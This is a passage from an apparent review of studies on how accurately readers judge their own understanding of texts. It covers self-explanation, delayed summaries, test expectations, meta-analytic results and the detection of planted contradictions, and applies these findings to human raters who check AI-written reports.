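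Linderholm and Zhao made that comparison in *The impact of strategy instruction and timing of estimates* (2008), although they measured absolute accuracy. Readers with high working-memory capacity estimated their scores most accurately when they were told to use an explanation strategy and made the estimates immediately. The strategy made no difference for readers with low capacity. This is roughly what the overload account predicts, but the low-capacity readers were also more accurate overall, which is hard to explain if they lacked attention for monitoring.

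On this evidence, overload is a reasonable guess about why self-explanation might fail for a particular reader, but not an established limit on the method.

### Expecting to explain

An easier alternative might be to tell readers that they will have to explain a text later, in the hope that this changes how they read. Fukaya tested this idea in 2013 in two experiments with college students, who read five texts each. Some students expected to explain the texts but never did, others explained each text after reading it, and a control group did neither.

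In both experiments, the ratings of students who produced explanations matched their test results better than did the ratings of the other two groups, including the group that only expected to explain.

In a pooled analysis of seven reports, with 289 participants in total, people who expected to explain a text understood it better by about half a standard deviation. The estimate is imprecise (0.10 to 0.91 standard deviations), but together with Fukaya's result it suggests that people can read more carefully without becoming better judges of what they have understood.

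If Fukaya's result carries over to raters, having them write a justification for every approval would help them judge their own understanding more than warning them that a supervisor may ask for one. This is an inference, because Fukaya's students were not approving anything or answering to a supervisor.

### Telling readers what kind of question to expect

Expecting a particular kind of test does help, which is a little surprising given Fukaya's result. This may be because a description of the test shows readers what counts as understanding, which they can't learn just from being told "you will have to explain this."

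In the first of their four experiments of 2019, Griffin and colleagues had 120 students read six texts of 650 to 900 words and predict after each how many of five questions they would get right. The students later took two tests on each text, one about details and one requiring inferences. For the text on volcanoes, one detail question was how many volcanoes lie around the edge of the Pacific, and one inference question was where a volcano is least likely to occur.

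One group was told to expect tests of their memory for specific details, and another to expect tests of their ability to connect different parts of the text. Both groups also practised on three other texts with sample questions of the kind they expected. A third group was told only that there would be a test.

Students who expected detail questions predicted their scores on the detail tests much more accurately than their scores on the inference tests (d = .89, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). Those who expected inference questions predicted their inference scores more accurately (d = .69). Students who had heard nothing about the questions predicted their detail scores more accurately, but by a smaller margin (d = .39).

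Despite this improvement, readers who expected inference questions became worse at predicting their memory for details, and no technique in the four experiments improved both kinds of judgment. The expectation seems to have changed what readers asked themselves when judging their own learning. That is fine for a rater who has to follow an argument, but perhaps less so for one who also has to judge how well they remember the figures in it.

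The second experiment, with 80 students, separated the description from the sample questions. The description worked on its own, but the samples had no effect without it, and students who practised on inference questions were still better at predicting their results on the detail questions. Griffin and colleagues suggest that these students took the inference questions for difficult memory questions, because years of school had taught them to expect those. Each group had only 20 students, and the difference between the two methods was barely statistically significant, so it would be good to replicate this result before relying on it.

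In the same experiment, students who read that the tests would require connections predicted lower scores than students who read that the tests would cover details (d = .85). Some of that caution was justified, because the inference questions were harder.

In the third experiment, 72 students learned what kind of test to expect only after they had read all six texts, just before making their predictions. Those who were told to expect inference questions, and saw samples, still judged their understanding more accurately than their memory (d = .57). Since they could no longer change how they had read, they must have used impressions from reading that they would otherwise have ignored. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, so knowing in advance may also help readers to notice the right things as they read.

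A one-sentence instruction that can come after the reading would be appealing on a rating form. It could, for example, tell raters to judge whether they could explain how the evidence leads to the recommendation. No one in these experiments used such a form, and the students in the third experiment also had sample questions to work through.

The 2025 geoscience study suggests that the benefit of accurate test expectations may be limited. Its students also knew what kind of question was coming, but they still judged their understanding poorly, perhaps because the right expectation can't make up for overlapping texts.

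Griffin and colleagues also found that when readers had the texts in front of them during the test, their scores rose substantially only on questions about details. The texts didn't state the answers to the inference questions. The people who checked the geoscience questions did very well with the texts open, so the benefit of open texts must depend on the questions or on who answers them. A rater can look back at a report and find any number in it, but still not see why the conclusion follows.

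### Producing cues, noticing them and choosing among them

Readers can misjudge their understanding for different reasons. They may never have done anything that would show how well they understood the text. They may have missed a clue, such as losing track of the argument halfway down a page, because they were already concentrating on the next sentence. Or they may have noticed the clue but based their rating on something else, such as how interesting the topic was.

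Self-explanation and delayed summaries produce useful cues for judging understanding. Rereading leaves more attention for noticing those cues, which would explain why it helps mainly readers with little attention to spare. A description of the test helps readers choose which cues to use. Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues write in *When Analogies Harm* (2018) that one prevailing explanation for poor accuracy is that students do not seem to know what they should base their judgments on.

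Many cues can mislead readers about how well they understand a text. Tes' *Research corner* reports that in two experiments on illustrations by Jaeger and Wiley (2014), readers judged their understanding less accurately when texts had decorative pictures. Jaeger and Wiley also asked readers what they had based their judgments on. According to Griffin and colleagues, readers who mentioned cues from the situation model were better at predicting their results on inference tests, but not on memory tests.

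If self-explanation produces cues and a test description helps readers choose among them, readers who get both should do better than readers who get only one. If the description only leads readers to explain more to themselves as they read, adding it to self-explanation should help little.

The fourth experiment of 2019 tested this with 160 students in four groups of 40. One group explained the texts to themselves, one expected inference questions, one did both, and one did neither. The test statistics that Griffin and colleagues give imply roughly these improvements in relative accuracy over the group that did neither:

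| Group | Improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Self-explanation only | .27 |
| Test expectation only | .28 |
| Both | .41 |

Students who got both techniques were reliably more accurate than students who got only one (d = .52 in each case). Griffin and colleagues conclude that the techniques contribute separately, because the benefit of one did not shrink significantly when the other was present.

That conclusion seems a bit too strong. If the benefits had added up fully, the third figure would have been about .55. Each technique added only about half as much when combined with the other as it did alone. With 40 students per group, this shortfall could as easily be due to chance as real. The experiment does show that combining the techniques is worthwhile, but not how much their effects overlap.

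The idea of three separate obstacles is also less certain than the results, because Griffin and colleagues did not measure readers' expectations or the cues readers used in any of the four experiments. They inferred both from the pattern of accuracy.

### Practice tests

The most direct way to find out whether someone has understood a text is to test them on it. Maki and Serra reported in 1992 that students predict their results more accurately after a practice test on the same texts. But a student who has just got one question out of five right can predict a low score next time from that result alone, without monitoring their understanding. For this reason, judgments people make after a test are generally more accurate than those they make before it.

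A practice test also strengthens memory for whatever it covers, so it can change what the student is trying to judge. How well it predicts performance on the final test presumably depends on how closely the final questions resemble the practice questions. For this reason, Griffin and colleagues always took their sample questions from other texts, and these samples alone had no effect.

People don't always make good use of having taken a test, either. In the 2003 keyword experiment, the two less accurate groups took a test but didn't use it well when they chose what to reread.

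Someone also has to write the questions. A teacher can write them once for a textbook and reuse them for years. But anyone who understands a new AI report well enough to write good inference questions about it could review the report instead.

### Questions that readers write themselves

Readers can avoid that problem by making up their own questions. Bugg and McDaniel compared this with rereading in *Selective Benefits of Question Self-Generation and Answering for Remembering Expository Text* (2012). They divided 48 students into three groups of 16, who read four passages of about 300 words on subjects such as spiders and Antarctica. One group read each passage twice. The other two read each passage once and then wrote three questions about it, with answers, as if they were teachers preparing a test. One of these groups had to ask about details, and the other had to write conceptual questions,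 whose answers combined information from at least two sentences.

After all four passages, the students predicted how well they would remember the details and the concepts of each. They then took a test with both kinds of question. On the conceptual questions they did as follows:

| Group | Predicted | Obtained | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reread | 75% | 50% | +25 points |
| Wrote detail questions | 70% | 47% | +23 points |
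| Wrote conceptual questions | 69% | 66% | +3 points |

Writing conceptual questions almost eliminated overconfidence, mainly because the group that wrote them scored higher. All three groups made similar predictions. Bugg and McDaniel attribute the result more to better recall than to better monitoring.

On detail questions, the same students expected to score 76% but scored 47%, so they were overconfident by 29 points. If they had become better judges of their own learning, they would not have misjudged the details so badly in the same session.

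Relative accuracy was close to zero in all three groups, and none of the averages differed reliably from zero. For conceptual questions, it averaged -.16 among the students who had written conceptual questions and .04 among those who had reread. The groups were small and there were only four passages, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of one in the results.

Writing questions may have failed where self-explanation worked because the students had the passage in front of them while they wrote, and nearly all of their answers were correct. The task can't have felt much harder for a passage they had understood badly, so it gave them little evidence of how well they had understood it. However, self-explainers also have the text in view, so this can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps a reader can choose three easy places to ask about, while someone who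 explains every paragraph has to deal with the hard ones too. Bugg and McDaniel also mention that their students made their judgments after finishing all the passages, while the self-explainers in the 2008 study judged each text immediately.

Writing questions also improved learning mostly on the material the questions covered. About 28% of students' conceptual questions overlapped with questions on the test. Students with more overlap scored 77%, while those with less scored 58%, not far above the rereaders' 50%. A rater who writes three questions about a long report may learn those three points well and little about the rest.

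### Time and training

The experiments differ a good deal in how much work they gave readers, and in how much preparation the work needed:

| Task | Extra work per text | Preparation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rereading | A full second reading | None |
| Self-explanation | About 46 seconds on top of two readings | One instruction and a short example |
| Test description | None | One sentence, sometimes with sample tests |
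| Practice test | A test on the text | Someone has to write the questions |
| Own conceptual questions | Three questions with answers | An example, a practice passage and individual feedback |

A thirty-page report at 400 words a page is about fifteen times as long as one of the texts from 2008. At the pace of those students, reading it twice would take a little over 80 minutes, and explaining it during the second reading would add about 12 minutes. These estimates assume that time grows in proportion to length, which these experiments did not test. Later paragraphs may take longer to explain because there is more earlier material to connect them to.

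The test description takes by far the least effort, and readers may be able to use it again without help. In the 2019 experiments, readers applied it to texts on topics they had not practised on, though always within a single session. Self-explanation has to be repeated for every text, and Griffin and colleagues see no reason to think that doing it for one text helps readers judge their understanding of the next without it. The two are easy to combine, and *Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context* (2016) reports a trial that did so in a university course.

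For an organisation that employs raters, self-explanation has the drawback that, unlike summaries and keywords, it leaves no written record. The 2008 researchers relied on reading times to check that their students were doing something extra. Students in a laboratory have little reason to hurry, but a rater with a queue of reports could skip the explaining, and the only visible sign would be that they finished sooner.

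## Pooled results, replications and classroom trials

Most of the experiments described so far had between 20 and 40 readers in each group, too few for any one of them to settle much. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *To What Extent Do Situation-Model-Approach Interventions Improve Relative Metacomprehension Accuracy?*, combined many of them with similar studies. (The same three researchers produced the estimate of .24 for readers without help.)

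Prinz and colleagues' search found 800 records, of which 17 met their criteria. Each study had to compare readers who did one of the tasks with readers who did none, and its questions had to require inference or application. They left out studies in which readers could consult the texts during the test, and any task with only one suitable study, such as Bugg and McDaniel's question writing. That left 28 effects and 2,236 participants.

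Relative accuracy averaged .14 without a task and .41 with one. If these were gammas, readers would order about 57 of every 100 pairs of texts correctly without a task and about 70 with one. The average without a task is lower than .24, perhaps because all of these studies tested inferences and several had schoolchildren as participants.

The improvement corresponds to a Hedges's g of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.60). Hedges's g is d with a correction for small samples.

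The effects varied a good deal around that average. I-squared, the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 65%. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in a new study of this kind could be anywhere from about -0.1 to 1.0, so the task would probably help but might do nothing.

Here are the results for each task, with its effect on test scores in the last column:

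| Task | Effects | Relative accuracy, g | Comprehension, g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test expectancy | 3 | 0.84 (0.40 to 1.27) | 0.36 (-0.01 to 0.72) |
| Delayed diagrams | 2 | 0.72 (0.22 to 1.21) | 0.11 (-0.28 to 0.50) |
| Delayed summaries | 6 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77) | -0.17 (-0.39 to 0.05) |
| Concept maps | 2 | 0.47 (-0.08 to 1.03) | 0.67 (0.22 to 1.13) |
| Delayed keywords | 7 | 0.34 (0.08 to 0.61) | 0.06 (-0.16 to 0.27) |
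| Self-explanation | 2 | 0.34 (-0.20 to 0.89) | 0.37 (-0.09 to 0.82) |
| Rereading | 6 | 0.32 (0.02 to 0.61) | 0.18 (-0.06 to 0.42) |

None of the differences in accuracy between tasks remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the accuracy column is not a reliable ranking. Prinz and colleagues nevertheless suggest that test expectancy may be particularly effective. That seems premature, because all three of its effects come from the 2019 paper by Griffin and colleagues, and other researchers might well have found something different.

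The self-explanation row is the hardest to interpret. Its average combines an experiment in which self-explanation worked very well (0.89, from the same 2019 paper) with one in which it may have done harm (-0.32, from Jaeger and Wiley in 2014). The two experiments had similar students, texts and procedures. Jaeger and Wiley's self-explainers were, if anything, less likely than other students to report using cues from the situation model. Prinz and colleagues suspect that reading and explaining at the same time overloaded them, and note that self-explanation has consistently helped when students did it during a second reading. Jaeger and Wiley had fewer than 25 students in each group, so chance could explain why their result was negative, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two experiments. Until that difference is explained, raters would be safer explaining a report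 during a second reading, although they would have to be paid for both readings.

### Effects on understanding itself

Summaries, keywords and diagrams produced after a delay did not measurably improve comprehension. The average across all 15 effects was -0.03 (-0.17 to 0.11), and for university students alone it was -0.05 (-0.24 to 0.14). These intervals are consistent with a very small benefit at most.

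Delayed summaries may even lower test scores. In the 2010 experiment, typical readers answered an average of 5.8 out of 10 questions correctly after delayed summaries and 6.3 without them, a statistically reliable difference. Perhaps writing five summaries tired them, or lengthened the time between reading and the test.

The lack of a benefit does weaken the objection that writing only strengthens memory for the texts a reader already remembers well. One experiment with 22 readers per group could easily have missed a rise in average scores, but 15 effects together are less likely to. (The tests asked for inferences, however, so a gain in memory for details could still have escaped notice.)

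Concept maps and self-explanation, which readers did while reading, together improved comprehension by 0.52 (0.20 to 0.84), reliably more than the delayed tasks did, even after correction. The two kinds of task improved relative accuracy about equally, by 0.41 and 0.45. If this carries over to raters, an organisation that wants them to understand more should give them a task to do while they read. A delayed summary would only help them find out what they had not understood.

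### Who ran the studies

Keith Thiede, who co-authored both of the 2003 papers, also co-authored most of the studies in the meta-analysis. Sorting the 28 effects by whether he was an author gives this picture:

| Authorship | Effects | Above zero | Average g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thiede a co-author | 20 | 19 | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) |
| Thiede not an author | 8 | 3 | 0.18 (-0.12 to 0.49) |

The averages do not appear in Prinz and colleagues' paper. They are a rough recalculation from the effects listed there, but the contrast is large.

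This doesn't mean anything is wrong with the original work, since people who have run a procedure many times may run it better. The two sets of studies also differ in other ways. Of the five effects at or below zero in the second row, two come from a single group of primary-school pupils and two from experiments on rereading. The fifth is Jaeger and Wiley's result on self-explanation. Wiley is a regular co-author of Thiede's, so people close to the original group have published failures too. The three positive effects in that row all come from delayed tasks, one with keywords and two with diagrams.

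Delayed summaries have less independent support. Five of their six effects are positive, and all five come from three papers that Thiede co-authored. The sixth comes from Engelen and colleagues (2018), who asked primary-school pupils to summarize texts after a delay. The pupils' relative accuracy averaged .05 with summaries and .17 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Excluding this experiment would raise the average effect of delayed summaries from 0.49 to about 0.64. That could be justified because raters are adults, but the estimate would then depend entirely on one research group.

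A later experiment at Idaho State University, which apparently had no authors from the original group, tested 102 students. The students read six texts of under 400 words. One group then did a word search for two minutes and wrote a summary of each text from its title, another group spoke its summaries aloud, and a control group did a longer word search. Relative accuracy was close to zero in the control group and about .35 higher in the group that wrote summaries (interval .07 to .63). The speaking group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. The researchers had to replace that entire group because of a recording fault, so the comparison between writing and speaking is less secure than the one between writing and no summary.

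The gain of .35 is similar to the gains of .3 to .45 in the original experiments. Ma's thesis found no such effect. Delayed summaries probably help adults judge their own understanding, but the independent evidence is one success and one failure, both with modest samples.

### Small groups and noisy correlations

A gamma from six texts is a very noisy measurement. A reader who rates six texts at random, without ties, will get a gamma of .47 or higher about one time in seven. With four texts, the number used in several of the experiments, a random rater will get .67 or higher about one time in six.

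Averaging over readers removes much of this noise, but only if there are enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46, an experiment with two separate groups needs about 75 people in each. In the meta-analysis, the median group that did a task had 38 people, which gives roughly an even chance. Yet 20 of the 28 effects were statistically significant. Some studies had much larger groups, or tested the same students with and without the task, which improves the odds. Another possible reason is that researchers did not publish some of their failures.

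Prinz and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results were missing. They used trim-and-fill, a method that adds imaginary studies until the results spread symmetrically around the average. It added four studies and lowered the average effect to 0.41 (0.28 to 0.54). They conclude that publication bias made a negligible difference. That may be right, but the method relies on the shape of the results to estimate which studies are missing, and it can't account for one research group getting larger effects than others.

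None of this makes an average effect of zero likely. A team trying one of these tasks for the first time could reasonably guess that the true average is somewhat below 0.4.

### A test description on its own

In the 2019 experiments, telling readers that the test would require them to connect ideas improved their judgments even without sample questions, which made it look like the easiest method.

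Brasfield (2024), in *A Metacomprehension Study*, a dissertation at the University of Alabama, tried something similar with 131 students, who read five of the texts that Griffin and colleagues had used. Brasfield told one group to expect comprehension tests, and explained that this meant connecting ideas across a text, making inferences and combining new information with what they already knew. The other group expected tests of their recall of details. Neither group received sample questions. Everyone then took the inference tests from the 2019 study.

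The two groups did not differ reliably in relative accuracy, which averaged about .25 across all students. In the first of the 2019 experiments, students who had both the description and the samples averaged .53.

The discrepancy may mean that sample questions are necessary after all, or that the effect of a description is smaller than it looked with 20 students per group. Brasfield also mentions motivation, but the study measured it only for the final test. In any case, a one-sentence instruction on a rating form now looks less promising than it did on the 2019 evidence alone. Adding two or three worked examples of the questions a rater should be able to answer would be a sensible precaution.

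### Children

School studies are less relevant to raters than studies of adults, but they give some idea of when delayed tasks fail.

De Bruin and colleagues (2011) had children write keywords after a delay. Sixth and seventh graders became more accurate at judging their own understanding, but fourth graders did not. In the experiment that compared two age groups, sixth graders' accuracy averaged .42 with keywords and .00 without, while fourth graders' averaged .11 and .18. The older children who judged their understanding better also made better choices about what to study again. Engelen and colleagues also found no benefit from keywords in primary school.

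Prinz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled all the delayed tasks. The average effect was 0.62 for university students and 0.31 for schoolchildren, although the difference just missed statistical significance. They suggest that the quality of what a reader writes may matter. If a child's five keywords are unimportant facts, writing them won't reveal much about whether the child followed the text. An adult reading far outside their own field might have the same trouble picking out the central ideas, but none of these studies tested that.

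In the largest of the school studies, from 2017, relative accuracy averaged .41 with delayed keywords and .04 without. Of the 480 pupils with test scores, only 349 had accuracy figures. Presumably many of the others gave every text the same rating or got the same score on every test. The result therefore applies only to pupils who saw some difference between the texts.

Hepner, Oudman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving (meta)comprehension*, tested whether people judge their own understanding better when they can compare their work with a good example. In the study, 258 secondary-school pupils in Singapore and Spain read four texts and completed diagrams of the causes and effects in each. Some then received one or two model diagrams, with or without instructions for assessing their own.

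Neither the models nor the instructions made the pupils' judgments more accurate. Comprehension improved most with two models, and pupils who had both models and instructions made better decisions about what to restudy. Because every pupil completed diagrams, the experiment could not test whether the diagrams themselves helped. The results suggest that showing raters an expert's summary after they have written their own might improve their understanding, and perhaps their choice of what to reread, without making them better at judging what they understood.

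### A university course, and whether better judgments lead to more learning

*Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context* reports a trial in a research-methods course that combined self-explanation with a description of what a comprehension test requires. According to Brasfield, the students read five texts and could restudy them before the test. Those in the treatment group also wrote and answered questions about how the paragraphs fitted together, while the comparison group knew only that a comprehension test was coming.

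The treatment group had better relative accuracy, restudied more strategically and learned more. Absolute accuracy also differed between the groups. These results are encouraging because the students were studying the material for a course. But the trial can't show which part of the treatment was responsible. As Brasfield points out, writing and answering questions improves learning by itself, so the higher scores may not have come from better judgments. The students also took the test after restudying, so the accuracy measure may not reflect how well they judged the texts when deciding what to restudy.

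Brasfield's own experiment avoided that problem by having students choose their texts before any test. Students with higher relative accuracy chose texts they had rated low slightly more consistently (r = -.21, where a negative value means choosing low-rated texts), and they did better on the final test (r = .25). However, choosing low-rated texts did not predict a better final score. In the 2003 keyword experiment, too, better choices could not fully explain the additional learning.

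In *Effects of keyword tasks and biasing titles on metacognitive monitoring and recall*, Lippmann, Danielson and colleagues (2020) looked for the additional learning with a procedure close to the one from 2003. They had 213 students write keywords either immediately or after a delay, recall the texts, restudy any they chose, and recall them again. Both groups improved, but the delayed-keyword group improved no more than the immediate-keyword group.

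The type of test may have mattered, since Lippmann and colleagues asked for free recall and the 2003 tests used questions. Still, the evidence that these tasks help people judge their understanding is much stronger than the evidence that they lead people to learn more. A rater who correctly identifies the report they understood least still has to reread it well to understand it better.

### Overconfidence

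Almost all of the evidence so far concerns relative accuracy. *The keyword effect* (Waldeyer and Roelle, 2020), a replication of the 2005 study by Thiede and colleagues, also measured bias. Relative accuracy averaged .43 with delayed keywords and .11 without, but bias was no lower.

The keywords also raised test scores by about half a standard deviation, which is unusual for a delayed task. If overconfidence did not fall, the students' expectations must have risen by roughly as much as their scores. But with 36 students in each group, Waldeyer and Roelle could have missed a modest reduction in bias.

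The Idaho State experiment supports the same conclusion. The students who wrote summaries expected about as many correct answers as the control group did, and got about as many, so they can't have been much less overconfident.

Lippmann and colleagues report a reduction in overconfidence, but their measure makes it hard to interpret. Students rated how much they had learned from 1 ("very little") to 6 ("very much"). The researchers then divided the 60 pieces of information in each text into six equal bands and subtracted each student's band from their rating. Students recalled only about 5 pieces of information per text on average, so most of them must have fallen in the lowest band. The bias score was therefore little more than the rating minus one. It averaged 2.08 with immediate keywords and 1.79 with delayed ones. Delayed keywords thus made students rate their learning lower, which may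 be useful. But a student who remembers five facts and gives a rating of 3 isn't necessarily overconfident, because they may think five facts is a fair amount.

The study also had no group without keywords, so it could compare delayed keywords only with immediate ones. The students wrote more keywords immediately (about four per text) than after a delay (about two and a half), and those who wrote more tended to be more overconfident on this measure. Immediate keywords might therefore have raised one group's ratings as much as delayed keywords lowered the other's.

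Bias matters for raters because they need a cutoff to accept or reject a report. For example, a rater might approve a report only if they expect to answer at least 60% of the questions on it correctly. The figures below are invented for a case in which a delayed summary gives the rater perfect relative accuracy but leaves average bias unchanged.

| Report | Expected, no summary | Expected, delayed summary | Obtained |
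| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 65% | 40% |

With a summary, gamma rises from .20 to 1, but average overconfidence stays at 25 points. The rater approves all four reports without a summary and still approves all four with one, including two they did not understand well enough.

The summary would still be useful to an organisation that knew about the overconfidence. The organisation could raise the cutoff by 25 points, to 85%. The rater who had written summaries would then correctly approve A and B and reject C and D. The rater who had not would approve only A and send back B, which they had understood well enough. So an organisation can correct a steady bias by moving the cutoff, but not a poor ranking.

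Finding out how far to move the cutoff would require testing raters on at least some of the reports. The correction would also work less well if overconfidence varied between kinds of report. Raters could instead reopen the reports they think they understood least, such as the bottom third of each batch. This needs no cutoff because it depends only on the ranking.

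## Why understanding a text is not the same as finding its errors

Reopening the reports they understood least will help a rater catch more errors only if understanding a report better makes its errors easier to see. For a summary to lead to a better sign-off, several things have to happen in order:

1. The rater learns what they have not understood.
2. They act on it, by rereading the report or referring it to someone else.
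3. They understand more as a result.
4. They notice an error they would otherwise have missed.
5. They let the error change their verdict.

Experiments with students give fairly good evidence that writing a summary after a delay helps people recognize what they have not understood, at least when they rank several texts by how well they understood them. It is less clear that they then learn more by rereading. In a 2003 experiment, students who wrote keywords after a delay scored no higher than the others on the first test but did learn more from rereading. Lippmann and colleagues found no such gain.

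The students in the experiments never had to notice an error, because the researchers chose texts they believed were correct. The students also didn't have to approve or reject anything.

### How a rater's task differs from a student's

| | Student in an experiment | Rater of AI output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Presumably correct | May contain errors |
| Judgment | Ranks several texts | Often accepts or rejects a single one |
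| Access to the text | Works from memory | Has it open |
| Success | Answering set questions | Finding whatever is wrong, if anything is |

A student who can't follow a textbook passage can safely assume that the problem is their own reading. Wiley and colleagues describe a student preparing for an exam who restudies whatever she hasn't mastered, and for her that is the right response. A rater who can't follow a report may have misread it, or the report may not make sense. Rereading until everything fits is a good way to correct a misreading, but if the report is at fault, it gives the rater time to invent an interpretation in which the faulty argument works.

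The same difference may give raters a shortcut to finding errors. Suppose a rater tries to summarize the report on the hospital's drug supplier and can't say why the supplier with the lower prices comes out more expensive overall. That confusion may come from a mistake in the report, and the rater can ask about it without first understanding the report any better.

A delayed summary is probably less informative when the text is open, because the rater doesn't decide from memory. The average improvement that Prinz and colleagues found comes only from tests taken without the texts, so it may overestimate the benefit for raters. Raters would probably still benefit somewhat, because Griffin and colleagues found that open texts mainly helped readers answer questions about details.

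The lack of set questions may matter even more. Inference questions test whether a reader has grasped the main relations in a text, but a serious error can be anywhere, including in a unit conversion in an appendix. Some errors also can't be detected through comprehension alone. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes falsehoods, which conflict with a fact the reader may know, from contradictions between statements in the text. If the hospital report gives the rate of late deliveries as 4% when the true rate is 14%, a rater who understands every sentence would still have to know the true rate or look it up to notice the error.

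A rater with a single report has to decide whether they understand it well enough, but the delayed tasks have not reliably reduced overconfidence.

### An invented batch of 100 outputs

An example with made-up numbers shows how much a better ranking could help. A rater checks 100 outputs, 20 of which contain a serious error. The rater understands 50 outputs well and 50 poorly, and each half contains 10 of the errors. The rater catches 60% of the errors in the outputs they understand well and 20% in the rest, for a total of 6 + 2 = 8 errors.

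The rater then has time to reread 25 outputs. Suppose that rereading turns a poorly understood output into a well understood one and has no effect on the others. The number of additional errors the rater catches is

25 × (share of the reread outputs that were poorly understood) × 0.2 × 0.4

Here 0.2 is the share of outputs that contain an error, and 0.4 is the increase in the chance of catching one, from 20% to 60%.

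If summaries allow the rater to pick only poorly understood outputs, the share is 1 and they catch two more errors, for a total of 10. If they pick at random, the share is one half and they catch one more error, for a total of 9. In this example, perfect selection therefore catches just one more error per 100 outputs than random selection. If the rater doesn't reread or refer any outputs, the total stays at 8, however well they can rank them.

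Summaries take time. A rater who skipped them and reread 50 outputs at random would also catch 10 errors, so the summaries are worthwhile only if writing all 100 takes less time than rereading 25 outputs. If each output is a thirty-page report that takes 40 minutes to reread, the rater has less than 10 minutes to write each summary. If only three quarters of the outputs they pick to reread are ones they understood poorly, they have less than 5 minutes.

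Even a rater who understood all 100 outputs well would catch only 12 of the 20 errors.

These results depend heavily on how much understanding helps a rater notice errors. If understanding an output raised the chance of catching an error only from 20% to 30%, a rater would catch an average of 0.5 additional errors by rereading 25 well-chosen outputs and 0.25 by rereading 25 random ones. The student experiments do not estimate this effect. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted contradictions in texts.

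### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on politics and the media, the devaluation of the dollar, and the Black Death. In two of the three, the last two sentences contradicted each other. The students knew they had to look for possible contradictions, and an experimenter had shown them two examples in a practice text. They could take as long as they liked, with the text in front of them. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 4.

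The text on politics, for instance, said polls showed unexplained swings in voters' party loyalties. In one version, the next sentence explained "this stability" in their opinions. In another, the explanation ended with "thus stabilizing political opinions." The word "this" presents the stability as already mentioned, so readers have a reason to look back for it. The other version presents it as a new conclusion, which Glenberg and colleagues expected readers to accept with less scrutiny.

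Half of the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction. The other half read two introductory paragraphs first. In each row of the table, 47 students read a text of that kind:

| Length and wording | Missed the contradiction | Missed it and rated their understanding 3 or 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One paragraph, "already mentioned" | 5 (11%) | 3 (6%) |
| One paragraph, "new" | 15 (32%) | 7 (15%) |
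| Three paragraphs, "already mentioned" | 17 (36%) | 11 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs, "new" | 29 (62%) | 24 (51%) |

These are high rates for people who were looking for contradictions in texts of a few hundred words at most. A rater with a thirty-page report has far more sentences to compare, and the two that conflict may be many pages apart.

The students' ratings were also a weak guide to whether they had found the contradiction. Across all conditions, students missed it in 32% of the readings where they rated their understanding 3 or 4 (45 of 142) and 46% of those where they rated it 1 or 2 (21 of 46). The comparison probably understates the link, because finding a contradiction is a good reason to say that a text is hard to understand. Still, accepting every text a student felt they had understood would have let through many of the contradictions.

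The misses also didn't seem to come from a careless minority. If some students had been searching properly and others hadn't, most would have been overconfident about both of their contradictory texts or about neither. Instead, the numbers of students who were overconfident about both, one or neither were very close to what chance would produce if all the students who read texts of the same length were equally likely to be fooled. This is not a sensitive test with only two texts per student, but it doesn't support the idea that an organisation could solve the problem by dismissing its worst raters.

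Searching for errors also produces false alarms. On texts without a planted contradiction, students who read one paragraph reported a contradiction 17% of the time, and students who read three did so 30% of the time. The invented batch above does not include false alarms. A rater who wrongly flagged 30% of its 80 sound outputs would send back 24 of them.

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term, rather than actively checking their comprehension. This would explain why the students could miss a contradiction and remain confident. It also fits two earlier, unpublished studies by the same researchers, in which a statement near the end of a 1,600-word text on visual perception contradicted something readers had to infer. Nobody had told those readers to look for contradictions, and in each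 study more than 90% of them were confident that they understood the passage containing the contradiction. The researchers interviewed the readers after the second study and found none who had noticed the contradiction but not mentioned it.

The students in the main experiment expected true-or-false questions, which may have encouraged them to settle for understanding each sentence on its own. Glenberg and colleagues suggested that readers expecting an essay exam might try to organize the whole text, and that the introductory paragraphs might then help them find contradictions. A rater who knows that a summary is due might read this way too, but the 1982 experiment did not test the idea.

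### Knowing both facts without comparing them

A reader can miss a contradiction because they never took in one of the two statements, or because they took in both but never compared them. Delayed summaries are less useful in the second case, because a rater who understood both statements has no gap in understanding to discover.

Readers can apparently understand a text and still miss its errors. In an experiment described in *Text validation*, readers judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had already read, and missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the next experiment, the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions, and readers were about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. The earlier readers had therefore probably known enough to notice the conflicts they missed.

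*Realizing That You Don't Understand* reports that even 12-year-olds accepted a sizable proportion of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, even though they remembered the relevant information and could draw the necessary inferences.

This suggests that a specific question would help raters more than a general instruction to look for problems. Someone who has read the report can probably answer "Does the hospital have room for the orders that the savings depend on?" But whoever writes the question must already suspect where the error is.

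### Summaries that leave out or repair the flaw

A summary could, in principle, bring two conflicting statements together. Suppose the hospital report recommends switching to the new supplier, even though that supplier is cheaper only for bulk orders (page 4) and the hospital has no room to store them (page 21). A rater who has to condense thirty pages into one paragraph might put the two facts side by side and see that they undermine the recommendation.

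A rater might summarize the report as, "The hospital should switch, because the new supplier is cheaper for bulk orders." This summary is clear and coherent, but it omits the hospital's lack of storage space for those orders. Another rater might add that the hospital will need to rent more space, a solution that isn't in the report. Both could find the summary easy to write and conclude that they had understood the report.

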